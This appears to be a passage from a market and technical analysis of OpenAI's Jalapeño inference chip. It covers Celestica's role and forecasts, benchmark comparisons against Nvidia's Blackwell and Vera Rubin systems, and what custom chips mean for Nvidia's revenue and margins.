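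Investors may have learned more about Celestica than about Broadcom from the launch. They had known since October 2025 that Broadcom was working on OpenAI's chip. Celestica had referred only to a "digital native" customer, and did not name it as OpenAI until the July call. Many investors had probably guessed who the customer was, but the launch announcement made Celestica's role public. Part of the morning's gain may also have been a rebound from the day before.

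### OpenAI beside Google and AMD

Celestica already depends on a few large customers. Three of them provided 32%, 17% and 14% of its revenue in the second quarter, or 63% in total. The largest accounted for about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's racks can't have contributed to these figures, because Celestica had not yet begun delivering them.

Celestica builds servers for Google's TPUs, and Google is probably the hyperscaler behind much of its recent growth. Revenue from servers and storage rose 167% from a year earlier in the second quarter. Chawla attributed the rise mainly to an AI computing programme for a hyperscaler that Celestica didn't name. Celestica also sells switches to several hyperscalers, and revenue from networking rose 62%. Most of that growth came from switches that run at 800 gigabits per second, and Celestica has ten programmes under way for a generation that is twice as fast.

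AMD is the other new source of sales. In March, three months before Jalapeño's launch, Celestica and AMD announced that they would work together on Helios, AMD's rack of AI accelerators, according to I-Connect007. Celestica's work includes the switches that let the accelerators in a rack exchange data. Mionis also called this a multi-billion-dollar programme for 2027, and he sounded more enthusiastic about its growth than about that of the OpenAI programme.

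This mix gives Celestica some protection if OpenAI buys fewer of its own chips. OpenAI also plans to install six gigawatts of AMD hardware and may buy Google's TPUs. Celestica could build equipment for either, though it wouldn't necessarily win the same amount of work.

Losing OpenAI's business would hurt Celestica less while parts are scarce. Chawla said customers wanted more than Celestica's revenue forecasts allowed for, and that production was limited by materials rather than factory space. Some parts now take well over a year to arrive. If OpenAI cut its order, Celestica could use some of the factory space and standard components for other customers, but probably not the boards and racks it had made for Jalapeño.

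### Forecasts from April to October

Celestica raised its outlook for 2026 twice after the spring. Its view of 2027 improved far more.

| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | $19 billion | $20.5 billion | $21 billion |
| 2027 revenue | well above $25.5 billion | above $33.8 billion | $40 billion |

The first two figures for 2027 are derived from Celestica's growth forecasts. In April it expected to add "significantly more" than the $6.5 billion it was adding in 2026, and in July it expected to grow faster than 65%.

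On the July call, Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked what had changed most since April. Mionis named demand for AI computing, AMD's racks and 800-gigabit switches. He didn't mention OpenAI, although the launch had come between April and the call. Celestica had probably already included the OpenAI racks in its plans, since it has to order parts so far ahead. If so, Celestica had known for months what investors learned about 2027 from the launch.

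He did give a timetable for OpenAI, with first deliveries later in 2026 and mass production of the Jalapeño racks in 2027. Celestica also expects to work on the chips that follow. That later work matters more than the first year's sales because OpenAI plans to go from 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 to more than 5 in 2028. If Celestica built the same share of the racks at the same price per gigawatt, its sales of $3 billion to $5 billion would grow to roughly $12 billion to $19 billion. But OpenAI could bring in a second manufacturer by then.

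Third-quarter revenue rose 83% to $5.83 billion, above the top of Celestica's forecast, according to Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026). Analysts had expected $5.46 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Celestica Q3 2026* (2026). The adjusted operating margin reached a record 8.5%, and Celestica expects 9% in 2027. In his statement on the results, Mionis credited demand from hyperscalers and "frontier AI labs" but did not name any labs.

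Celestica has to add $19 billion in a single year to reach $40 billion. OpenAI's $3 billion to $5 billion would supply about a sixth to a quarter of that. Without OpenAI, the forecast would still imply growth of around 70%.

Customers' forecasts for 2028 were already "meaningfully higher" than Celestica's $40 billion outlook for 2027, counting only programmes that Celestica had won (Hsiao, 2026, *Celestica says awarded programs already put 2028 demand above its 2027 outlook*). OpenAI's plans for 2028 may account for some of the increase. Forecasts aren't firm orders, but some of Celestica's customers had made binding commitments for the next 12 to 18 months, according to deltasheets.

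### The shares after the launch

On June 30, Celestica was up 5.02% at $360.48, and one market-news feed attributed the gain to Jalapeño. That explanation is weak because OpenAI had unveiled the chip six days earlier, chip stocks rallied broadly on June 30, and a 5% move was about average for Celestica's shares that summer.

The gain added about $2 billion to Celestica's market value. For Jalapeño alone to justify that increase, investors would have had to expect about $900 million in additional orders every year, at Celestica's usual margin.

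| Date in 2026 | Share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | about $462 | $53 billion |
| June 29 | about $343 | $39 billion |
| June 30 | $360.48 | $41 billion |
| July 27 | $305.28 | $35 billion |

Even after the rise, the shares were 22% below their June 2 price. By July 27, the day Celestica published its second-quarter results, they had lost the whole gain and fallen a further 11%. In early June, investors were paying about 46 times the earnings Celestica expected for 2026. By late July, they were paying 27 times a higher earnings forecast. The business was doing better than Celestica had predicted, so the shares must have fallen mainly because investors were willing to pay less for its future growth.

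In July, Celestica reported revenue of $4.70 billion. Analysts had forecast $4.35 billion, according to Associated Press' *Celestica* (2026). Google lists price targets of $475 from Goldman Sachs on the day of the results and $500 from Stifel the day after, both more than 50% above the share price. Goldman had the same target in late May, before the launch and a month of falling share prices. The percentage gaps in Google's list imply that the shares had recovered to about $388 at some point after July 29.

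Investors responded more strongly to Celestica's $40 billion forecast than to Jalapeño's launch. On October 27, the morning after Celestica published the forecast, its shares were up 8%, according to International Business Times' *Celestica Stock Climbs 8% as AI Data Center Boom Drives 83% Revenue* (2026). That was two and a half times their gain on the morning of the launch, though both figures are from early trading.

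## How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips in tests that OpenAI published on August 25, 2026. It also wrote answers for individual users up to four times as fast. But by the time OpenAI has large numbers of Jalapeño chips, they will be competing with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Vera Rubin and was about equal in cost. Both sets of results came from early samples running an old model.

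### The claims made in June

In June, OpenAI claimed that Jalapeño had a clear lead in performance per watt over rival chips it didn't name. SiliconANGLE (2026) guessed that it meant Nvidia's. Broadcom's Hock Tan said Jalapeño was level with Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPUs, and according to Nusca, he meant efficiency as well as speed. If OpenAI was comparing Jalapeño with Blackwell, the two companies disagreed.

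The August results support OpenAI's version, and Tan's comparison with Blackwell now looks like an understatement. The comparison with TPUs is harder to judge. Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño beat every Google chip they had been able to test, but as of July, Google had not yet submitted results for its TPUv7 (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*).

### Throughput against speed

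An accelerator can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. It has to read the model's weights from memory to write each token. If it works on 100 answers at once, it can use much of what it reads for several of them, so it produces more tokens in total. But each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for the next token.

Engineers test a chip at many settings, from one request at a time to hundreds, and plot total throughput against the tokens per second that each user receives. The best results form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where raising throughput always lowers the speed for each user. Comparing chips fairly means comparing their total throughput at the same speed per user.

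OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. Each request had a prompt of roughly 8,000 tokens and an answer of roughly 1,000. The three models, all with published weights, were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. OpenAI used the GB200 for the comparison on GPT-OSS and the newer GB300 for the other two models.

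| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Same, Nvidia | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's lead | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Fastest tokens per second per user, Jalapeño | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Same, Nvidia | 535 | 169 | 182 |
| Shortest time for a whole request, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 1.65 s | 1.56 s |
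| Same, Nvidia | 1.80 s | 5.99 s | 5.31 s |

The throughput figures appear to count prompt and answer tokens together, since OpenAI labels them "mixed". OpenAI wrote that Jalapeño's lead was larger on OpenAI's unreleased models, but gave no numbers for them.

### One megawatt of chips

The DeepSeek results show where the lead comes from. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for the GB300. One megawatt is therefore enough for twice as many Jalapeño chips:

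| DeepSeek R1, one megawatt of rated chip power | Jalapeño | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,429 | 714 |
| Peak tokens per second per chip | about 13,700 | about 16,500 |
| Peak tokens per second per megawatt | 19.6 million | 11.8 million |
| Tokens per second per megawatt when each user gets 169 per second | 12.3 million | 0.12 million |

A single Nvidia GB300 does about 20% more work than a single Jalapeño chip, or 30% more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20% to 25%. Jalapeño does more work per megawatt because OpenAI can run two of them on the power one GB300 uses.

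At 169 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño's lead rises to about 104 times. At that speed, the GB300's fastest in the test, its throughput is 99% below its peak, while Jalapeño's is only 38% below. The ratio is a poor guide to savings because an operator would hardly ever run a GB300 that way. Similarly, Shan and colleagues note that the GB200 was handling one request at a time when Jalapeño had a 54-fold lead on GPT-OSS.

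Rated chip power also leaves out the ordinary processors, switches and cooling. Jalapeño's pair of racks draws about 160 kilowatts, which Shan and colleagues liken to the draw of a double-width GB300 rack. If a GB300 rack with its 72 chips drew the same 160 kilowatts, Jalapeño's lead when running DeepSeek would shrink from 1.7 times to about 1.5 times. But OpenAI measured sustained power of at most 550 watts per Jalapeño chip, well below the rating.

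### Guessing several tokens ahead

Most of these tests did not use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers. A small, quick model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are good, the large model runs far less often. Multi-token prediction is one version of this technique.

OpenAI also compared Jalapeño without multi-token prediction to a GB300 with it. According to ServeTheHome, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek fell to about 1.5 times the GB300's peak throughput per kilowatt and 2.2 times its speed in completing a whole request. These figures are probably the better estimate of what Jalapeño had shown by August, since companies that run Nvidia chips can already use multi-token prediction.

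Jalapeño should benefit from it too. OpenAI expects a further three- to fivefold improvement in response time at the same efficiency, but did not demonstrate this in the published tests.

Better software can also speed up Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT that ran GLM-5, a model slightly larger than DeepSeek R1, at up to 500 tokens per second per user on a server with Nvidia's B200 chips. The results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of Jalapeño's speed advantage comes from its software rather than the chip.

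### Where the efficiency comes from

On paper, Jalapeño has less computing power than Blackwell Ultra, the chip in Nvidia's GB300. It can do 13.4 quadrillion operations per second in a four-bit number format, compared with 15 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. But it can read 15.4 terabytes per second from memory, nearly twice the GB300's 8. This gives it more than twice as much memory bandwidth for each unit of computing power, which suits decode, where chips tend to wait for data.

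Jalapeño's bandwidth comes largely from HBM4, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB300 uses. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, also uses HBM4, so Jalapeño won't have this advantage over it.

Bandwidth alone doesn't explain the results. A trillion-parameter model takes up about half a terabyte in four-bit form, so a rack of 128 Jalapeño chips could in theory read all of it more than 2,000 times per second. OpenAI acknowledged at Hot Chips that real output is well below what this would allow. The chips spend much of the remaining time moving data and waiting for other parts of the system.

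OpenAI tried to reduce these delays in several ways:

- It divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own section of memory. A slice can keep the weights it needs nearby, along with its part of the KV cache, the stored record of the conversation so far. On a GPU, data has to pass through a more complicated memory system.
- Inside each slice, the weights stay in place while new data streams past them, according to TechInsights, which based this on OpenAI's patents. Moving data takes power, so moving less of it saves power as well as time.
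- A separate, fast network on the chip handles the exchanges that slices make most often, and a general network handles the rest.
- The same chips do both prefill and decode, so the KV cache doesn't have to travel from one group of chips to another. Parts that a stage doesn't need can shut off.

Nvidia's systems often benefit from the opposite approach, in which separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode so that operators can tune each group for its task. Shan and colleagues think this works well when demand is large and predictable. But when the mix of long prompts and long answers changes during the day, one group can sit idle while requests queue for the other. OpenAI gave up some efficiency for any given mix so that every chip can take the next request.

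The design also has a weakness: each core tries to fetch data before it needs it, and has to wait when it fetches the wrong data or fetches too late. Engineers must therefore tune their code very carefully, and OpenAI uses its coding tool Codex to search for good versions. TechInsights considers the software immature and a weak point, whereas Shan and colleagues call it "already proven".

OpenAI had some evidence for the more optimistic view. It got three models running well within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Each new model family still needs its own code, but that matters less to OpenAI, which mainly runs its own models, than to a company selling chips to many kinds of customers.

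### Against Vera Rubin

Richard Ho told Bloomberg that OpenAI chose the GB300 for the comparison because it was the leading chip on the public benchmark (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims its New Chips Can Outperform Nvidia Processors in Tests*, 2026). That was a reasonable choice, but Constantin, in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (2026), already called the GB300 superseded. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems were starting to reach customers in August. If OpenAI receives most of its Jalapeño chips at the end of 2027, Nvidia will have been selling Vera Rubin for more than a year.

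CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI hardware, published the first Vera Rubin measurements in July. It also used DeepSeek R1, with multi-token prediction and Nvidia's other optimizations turned on. Ibarra and colleagues compared those figures with their own results for the GB300:

- Up to 100 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt.
- At around 200, it produced roughly four times as much.
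- At 300, it produced 5.4 times as much, mainly because the GB300 could barely reach that speed.

At 300 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, enough for about 320 users at once. The GB300 could serve about 60 at that speed. Raising the speed to 350 cut Vera Rubin's total to 70,703, or about 200 users. These figures count only answer tokens and include the power for the whole data center, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's per-kilowatt figures.

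When Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño and Vera Rubin on the same basis, Jalapeño produced more answer tokens per megawatt, even though only Vera Rubin used speculative decoding. They argue that the comparison is fair because Nvidia and OpenAI finished their designs a month apart, in October and November 2025, and both were still improving their software.

But CoreWeave's measurements were a month older than OpenAI's, and performance can change quickly at this stage. Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled at some speeds in less than two weeks. Vera Rubin may also have improved a lot by late August, so a narrow lead would be weak evidence of which chip will be ahead in 2027.

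### Who ran the tests

OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures. SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that answers to a set of math problems were about as accurate on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have invented the results or gained speed by degrading the models. But SemiAnalysis did not run its full set of tests, and OpenAI chose which models to show.

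CoreWeave's Vera Rubin results had been checked even less by outsiders. The company used a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues hadn't independently verified its numbers. Nvidia had promised that by the end of September it would submit results that others could verify.

The benchmark was going out of date. It used single requests of fixed length, whereas real coding agents send long, growing conversations and pause while they use other tools. Nvidia points out that SemiAnalysis has moved this kind of test into "maintenance mode" in favor of AgentX, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions. Shan and colleagues hadn't seen any AgentX results for Jalapeño, and they warn that systems that do well on the simpler test may do worse on AgentX.

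Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a much larger advantage on AgentX, with Vera Rubin producing up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300 on the newer model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user and, as in OpenAI's 104-fold comparison, may be so high partly because the GB300 performed poorly at that speed.

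Long conversations take up a lot of memory, but Jalapeño shouldn't be at a disadvantage there. It has 216 gigabytes at 700 watts, while Vera Rubin has 288 gigabytes per chip at 1,800 watts or more, so Jalapeño has nearly twice as much memory per watt. The August tests did not measure whether OpenAI's software can manage that memory well over a long session.

### From samples to data centers

OpenAI tested the first version of the chip, and the ones it installs may perform better. A revised version was already in production in August, and Shan and colleagues expect it to deliver about 25% more performance per watt. OpenAI's engineers also plan to raise the clock speed from 1.70 to as much as 1.80 gigahertz.

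Running chips in large numbers is harder than running them in a lab. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that rack-sized systems fail in ways that smaller ones don't, and that engineers need time in production to learn to handle these failures. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but its own history supports the point. Ibarra and colleagues recall that the connections inside Nvidia's first Blackwell racks caused many reliability problems. OpenAI plans to collect reliability data with its data-center partners through January 2027.

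If a tenth of the chips were out of service at any time, the installed system would produce about a tenth less than expected from the benchmark. That would reduce a lead of 1.5 times to 1.35 times if Nvidia's systems never failed. Nvidia's systems also fail, so the lead would shrink only to the extent that Jalapeño failed more often.

### Cost as well as power

Unlike performance per watt, total cost of ownership includes the price of the hardware, along with the cost of electricity and the data center over the system's life. Ibarra and colleagues estimate it at $3.57 an hour for each Vera Rubin chip, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Vera Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is therefore slightly smaller per dollar than per megawatt.

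Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produce almost the same number of answer tokens per dollar. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom's profit margins, which are lower than Nvidia's. Only Vera Rubin's estimate includes speculative decoding, which typically cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of its previous level, so using it on Jalapeño could put Jalapeño ahead.

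Because OpenAI is short of power, it may still prefer Jalapeño even if the chip costs the same per token as Nvidia's. But if OpenAI used the chip's efficiency to produce, say, 20% more tokens from the same building, its total bill would also rise 20%. It would earn more only if it had enough paying customers for the extra tokens.

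## What custom chips mean for Nvidia's sales and margins

Custom chips are taking a growing share of AI computing, but by November 2026 they had neither reduced Nvidia's sales nor visibly lowered its prices. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, at a gross margin of about 75%. Jalapeño could replace at most about $50 billion of Nvidia's hardware in 2027, or 7% of the revenue Nvidia expects that year. OpenAI's plans for 2028 are about four times as large, and Nvidia's forecast doesn't extend that far.

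### Share, sales and prices

When commentators call a custom chip bad for Nvidia, they may mean that Nvidia loses share of inference, that it sells less hardware, or that it has to charge less. Any of these can happen without the others, because Nvidia's sales also depend on how much customers spend in total:

Nvidia's sales = size of the market × Nvidia's share

Suppose customers spend $100 billion on inference hardware in one year, and $80 billion of that goes to Nvidia. Two years later they spend $200 billion, but custom chips have cut Nvidia's share from 80% to 60%. Nvidia then sells $120 billion, 50% more than before. Its sales would shrink only if its share fell below 40%. If the market had grown by only 20%, the same loss of share would have reduced Nvidia's sales to $72 billion.

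Nvidia has already lost share to Broadcom while more than doubling its data-center sales. Its quarterly data-center revenue rose from about $51 billion to $107.6 billion in the year to October 2026, and Broadcom's quarterly AI revenue rose from about $5 billion to $16.7 billion in the year to August. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined AI revenue therefore fell from 91% to 87%. The Broadcom figures end earlier, and if Broadcom met its $21.7 billion forecast for the quarter to November 1, Nvidia's share was about 83%.

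A price cut would lower Nvidia's gross margin. At a margin of 75%, hardware that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $25. If Nvidia cut the price to $90, its margin would fall to about 72%. But a 12% rise in costs would also reduce the margin to 72%, so a lower margin wouldn't prove that competitors had forced Nvidia to charge less.

### How much of the market custom chips could take

On the day of Jalapeño's launch, Morningstar forecast that custom chips would take share from Nvidia's GPUs and reach 25% of AI computing. It gave no date and didn't explain how it measures computing, though the share depends heavily on the measure. TrendForce (2026), counting servers, already expected custom chips to be in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026. The research firm Omdia counts individual chips and expects companies to ship 10.5 million custom chips and 10.1 million GPUs in 2028, according to Yicai's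 *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026).

| Forecast | What it counts | Custom chips' share |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | AI computing | 25%, no date |
| TrendForce | AI servers shipped | 27.8% in 2026, nearly 40% by 2030 |
| Omdia | Chips shipped | 51% in 2028 |
| Omdia | Revenue | Behind GPUs until 2032 |

Omdia expects GPUs to keep bringing in more revenue than custom chips because each GPU costs much more. GPUs also draw more power. If every custom chip in Omdia's forecast drew 700 watts, like Jalapeño, and every GPU drew 1,800 watts, like Vera Rubin, custom chips would account for 29% of the power. Omdia's 51% and Morningstar's 25% could therefore be estimates of much the same market.

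Omdia's count of custom chips may be too low. Broadcom's customers plan to add about 20 gigawatts in 2028, enough for about 16 million chips if each used as much power as Jalapeño. Counterpoint's forecast for MediaTek implies about 19 million custom chips from all suppliers that year. Omdia may expect long delays or count chips differently.

Custom chips could challenge Nvidia's lead as early as 2027, according to *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance* (Chen, 2026). An analyst cited in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) said Google alone might build more accelerators that year than Nvidia sells, though Shilov added that this wouldn't necessarily be a problem for Nvidia. Google could use its chips to expand rather than to replace GPUs.

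Earlier forecasters greatly underestimated how fast the whole market would grow. In 2025, the research firm Yole Group expected GPU revenue to reach $215 billion a year by 2030, according to Signal Integrity Journal. Nvidia's data-center business, which also sells networking, now brings in that much in two quarters. Yole expected custom chips to reach $84.5 billion by 2030, but Broadcom alone expects $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, again including networking. In August 2025, Omdia thought growth in the AI chip market was probably peaking. Forecasts of Nvidia's market share are of little use for predicting its sales if the forecasts of total market size are this far off.

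### How much OpenAI could stop buying

Jalapeño can't replace the GPUs that OpenAI uses for training, and Nvidia's other customers can't buy it. OpenAI's Richard Ho told Axios that the company needed so many of the chips itself that "we can't imagine when we would be able to" sell them.

OpenAI is keeping its other suppliers, including the chip company Cerebras, and its chip chief called Nvidia a strong partner, according to Channelchek's *OpenAI’s New AI Chip Outperforms Nvidia’s GB300 in Two Key Benchmarks*. OpenAI has reason to praise a supplier it depends on, but its purchases support the statement. On its November earnings call, Nvidia named OpenAI among the companies that had adopted its Vera processors, the general-purpose chips that work alongside its GPUs, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

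OpenAI was also looking for other suppliers long before Jalapeño's launch. The investment firm Wedbush saw that search as a continuation of years of experiments rather than a break with Nvidia, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI’s chip shopping spree is noise, not a Nvidia nightmare*. But OpenAI has since made much larger commitments:

| Supplier | Planned capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | at least 10 GW | announced in 2025 |
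| AMD | 6 GW | announced in 2025 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW, for more than $20 billion | through 2028 |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chips) | 10 GW | through 2029, with 1.3 GW in 2027 |

The Cerebras figures come from TMTPost's *OpenAI博通联手发芯片，黄仁勋还能保持松弛吗？*. The Nvidia and AMD figures are the totals from October 2025, and OpenAI may have changed its plans since.

The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 are about an eighth of Nvidia's total, but that total is spread over several years. If OpenAI completed everything in the table, its own chips and Nvidia's would each provide 37% of the total capacity. OpenAI would then be using far more Nvidia hardware than it does today, but a much smaller share of its spending would go to Nvidia.

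Stacy Rasgon gave a figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for a Broadcom competitor, presumably Nvidia. At that rate, Nvidia would lose about $52 billion of sales in 2027 if each gigawatt of Jalapeño replaced a gigawatt of its systems. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028 and nearly matches calendar 2027. Based on its quarterly results and latest forecast, fiscal 2027 revenue would be about $424 billion, so fiscal 2028 revenue would be roughly $741 billion. Even if Nvidia had made no allowance for Jalapeño and lost the full $52 billion, its revenue would grow by 63%.

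The real loss will probably be smaller. Nvidia expects the leading AI labs to provide about 15% of its data-center revenue this year, or nearly $60 billion, and OpenAI is only one of them. Jalapeño could replace $52 billion of OpenAI's Nvidia purchases only if OpenAI were planning to increase them greatly. This is possible, since it's unclear whether the 15% includes hardware that cloud companies buy to serve the labs. But OpenAI wants more computing than it can get, so it may use many of the new chips alongside Nvidia's rather than in place of them.

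### Whether OpenAI can get a better price

Eastmoney's *分析师评OpenAI自研芯片影响* (2026) reports an August warning from Adrien Sanchez of Yole Group that Jalapeño threatened Nvidia's inference margins. Sanchez argued that OpenAI's benchmarks showed customers could design chips at least as efficient as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs for inference, the fastest-growing part of the business. He also noted that Nvidia still had the vast majority of the AI computing market and that its CUDA software kept customers tied to its chips.

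In the same article, Fion Chiu of TrendForce thought OpenAI would gradually rely less on Nvidia for inference. Alexander Harrowell of Omdia called custom chips the biggest competitive threat to Nvidia, because the largest cloud companies account for about half of AI infrastructure spending and either have their own chips or could develop them. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of those companies, estimated that its chip division would have annual revenue of about $50 billion if it sold all its 2026 production at market prices, according to TMTPost. That figure includes chips that aren't for AI, and it is still less than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in a single quarter.

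eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia* (2026) argues that depending on Nvidia's prices makes it hard for OpenAI to control its profits, and that shareholders will want evidence that it can. According to The Next Web (2026), large cloud companies use their own chips alongside Nvidia's because designing a chip costs them less than paying Nvidia's margins indefinitely.

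OpenAI could get lower GPU prices by convincing Nvidia that it could switch to Jalapeño, even if it never does. Suppose Jalapeño answered requests for 20% less than Nvidia's best system, counting hardware, electricity and buildings. Nvidia can't lower OpenAI's electricity or building costs, so it would have to match Jalapeño by cutting its hardware price. If hardware made up three quarters of the total cost of Nvidia's system, the price would have to fall by 27%, which would reduce Nvidia's gross margin on the sale from 75% to 66%.

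SemiAnalysis estimates that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin cost almost the same per token, so OpenAI can't yet ask Nvidia for that large a discount. It may be able to once it has improved Jalapeño's software. Even then, it could move only as much work off Nvidia's chips as its supply of Jalapeño chips allowed.

Nvidia also has good reasons to refuse a discount. It told investors in November that it charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with sites and money ready, according to Eastmoney. If it had to offer everyone a 10% discount to keep OpenAI's business, it would give up about $74 billion on its expected fiscal 2028 sales. Letting OpenAI buy $52 billion less would cost it about $38 billion in gross profit. Nvidia would be better off losing the orders, especially since it could probably sell the hardware to another customer.

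Nvidia says demand still exceeds supply. On the November call, it said every cloud customer was using all its Nvidia hardware. Some customers were renewing contracts for older Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original rental price, and rental prices for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. The cloud companies receive that rent, so it isn't evidence of what Nvidia charges. But customers wouldn't pay more for old chips if they could easily switch to something cheaper.

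Nvidia's software and supply chain also make it hard to replace, and Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that its real advantage was never the silicon. Large cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, and Nvidia has supply agreements through the end of the decade. The software protects Nvidia less at OpenAI, which has the resources to write code for its own chip, than at businesses that run many kinds of programs and have no chip team.

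Nvidia can help OpenAI without lowering its prices, for example by investing in the company, as it planned to do in 2025. It has also given guarantees totaling $118 billion, mostly to help others pay for data centers, and says it will concentrate this kind of support on land, power and buildings. An investment can make Nvidia's hardware more affordable to OpenAI, much as a discount would, but it doesn't reduce Nvidia's gross margin. Competition could therefore cost Nvidia money well before its gross margin fell.

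### Nvidia's results since the launch

In August, two months after the launch, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75.0%. In November it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Its margin was higher than a year earlier, so there was no sign of a general price cut.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
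| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | about $130 billion | 71–72% |

Data centers provided about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, which Nvidia called the fastest start of any product in its history.

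The largest cloud companies, which are the most likely to design their own chips, spent $60 billion with Nvidia, 23% more than in the previous quarter. Revenue from Nvidia's other data-center customers rose 18%. If custom chips were already replacing GPUs on a large scale, the cloud companies' purchases should have grown more slowly than the other customers'. The cloud companies may have bought some of the hardware for customers who asked for Nvidia's chips, but that would also show that GPU demand remained strong.

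Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter implies growth of 12% from the previous quarter, but the January quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that analysts had expected $125.1 billion for the quarter, less than Nvidia forecast. Revenue in the October quarter had beaten their estimate by almost $7 billion.

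Higher costs are a better explanation than price cuts for the expected fall in Nvidia's gross margin to 71–72%, although a 10% price cut would cause a fall of about the same size. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. Nvidia presumably wants to pass some of these costs on to customers, but it doesn't seem to expect to recoup all of them, since it expects its margin to recover only slightly, to 72–73%.

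Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said on the November call that the combination of hardware and software gave Nvidia confidence in its prices, but she didn't rule out adjusting them if competitors made that necessary. She also pointed to demand from AI agents, which carry out long tasks and now account for about 80% of all tokens. The price of a token had fallen by almost 60% since May, and Nvidia argued that this had increased token use enough to raise demand for hardware. If so, an efficient chip like Jalapeño could increase total demand for computing even as it competes with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, but the rise in rental prices supports it.

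### The shares around the August benchmarks

Nvidia's shares showed little reaction when OpenAI published its benchmarks on August 25, according to Channelchek. A search found no closing prices for Nvidia or Broadcom on August 25 or 26, so the size of their moves is unclear.

Nvidia was about to publish its quarterly results, which gave investors a much bigger reason to trade than Jalapeño did. Its shares had already fallen for seven days in a row, according to an August 25 Yicai headline from before the benchmarks came out. An investor who looked only at the price after the announcement could easily blame Jalapeño for a decline that started earlier. Nvidia's results could also have moved Broadcom's shares, since strong demand for GPUs suggests strong demand for AI hardware in general.

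If investors had thought the benchmarks would shift a lot of spending from Nvidia to Broadcom, Broadcom's shares should have outperformed Nvidia's in the hours after the announcement. We can't check this without minute-by-minute prices. Broadcom's shares fell by about 15% from around August 10 to September 2, so any boost from the benchmarks was too small or too brief to prevent a decline.

A small reaction was reasonable because OpenAI had already claimed a large lead in efficiency in June and had compared Jalapeño with a chip that Nvidia was replacing. Ordinary daily moves in Nvidia's share price could also have hidden a small change in how investors valued the company.

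Nvidia's share price in November is also hard to interpret. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, resigned on November 12 over personal conduct, and the shares fell for days. They rose more than 4% in late trading after Nvidia reported results on November 17. Wheatley attributes the rise to the strong results and forecast, but some of it may have reflected investors' relief that the company was still running normally without Huang.

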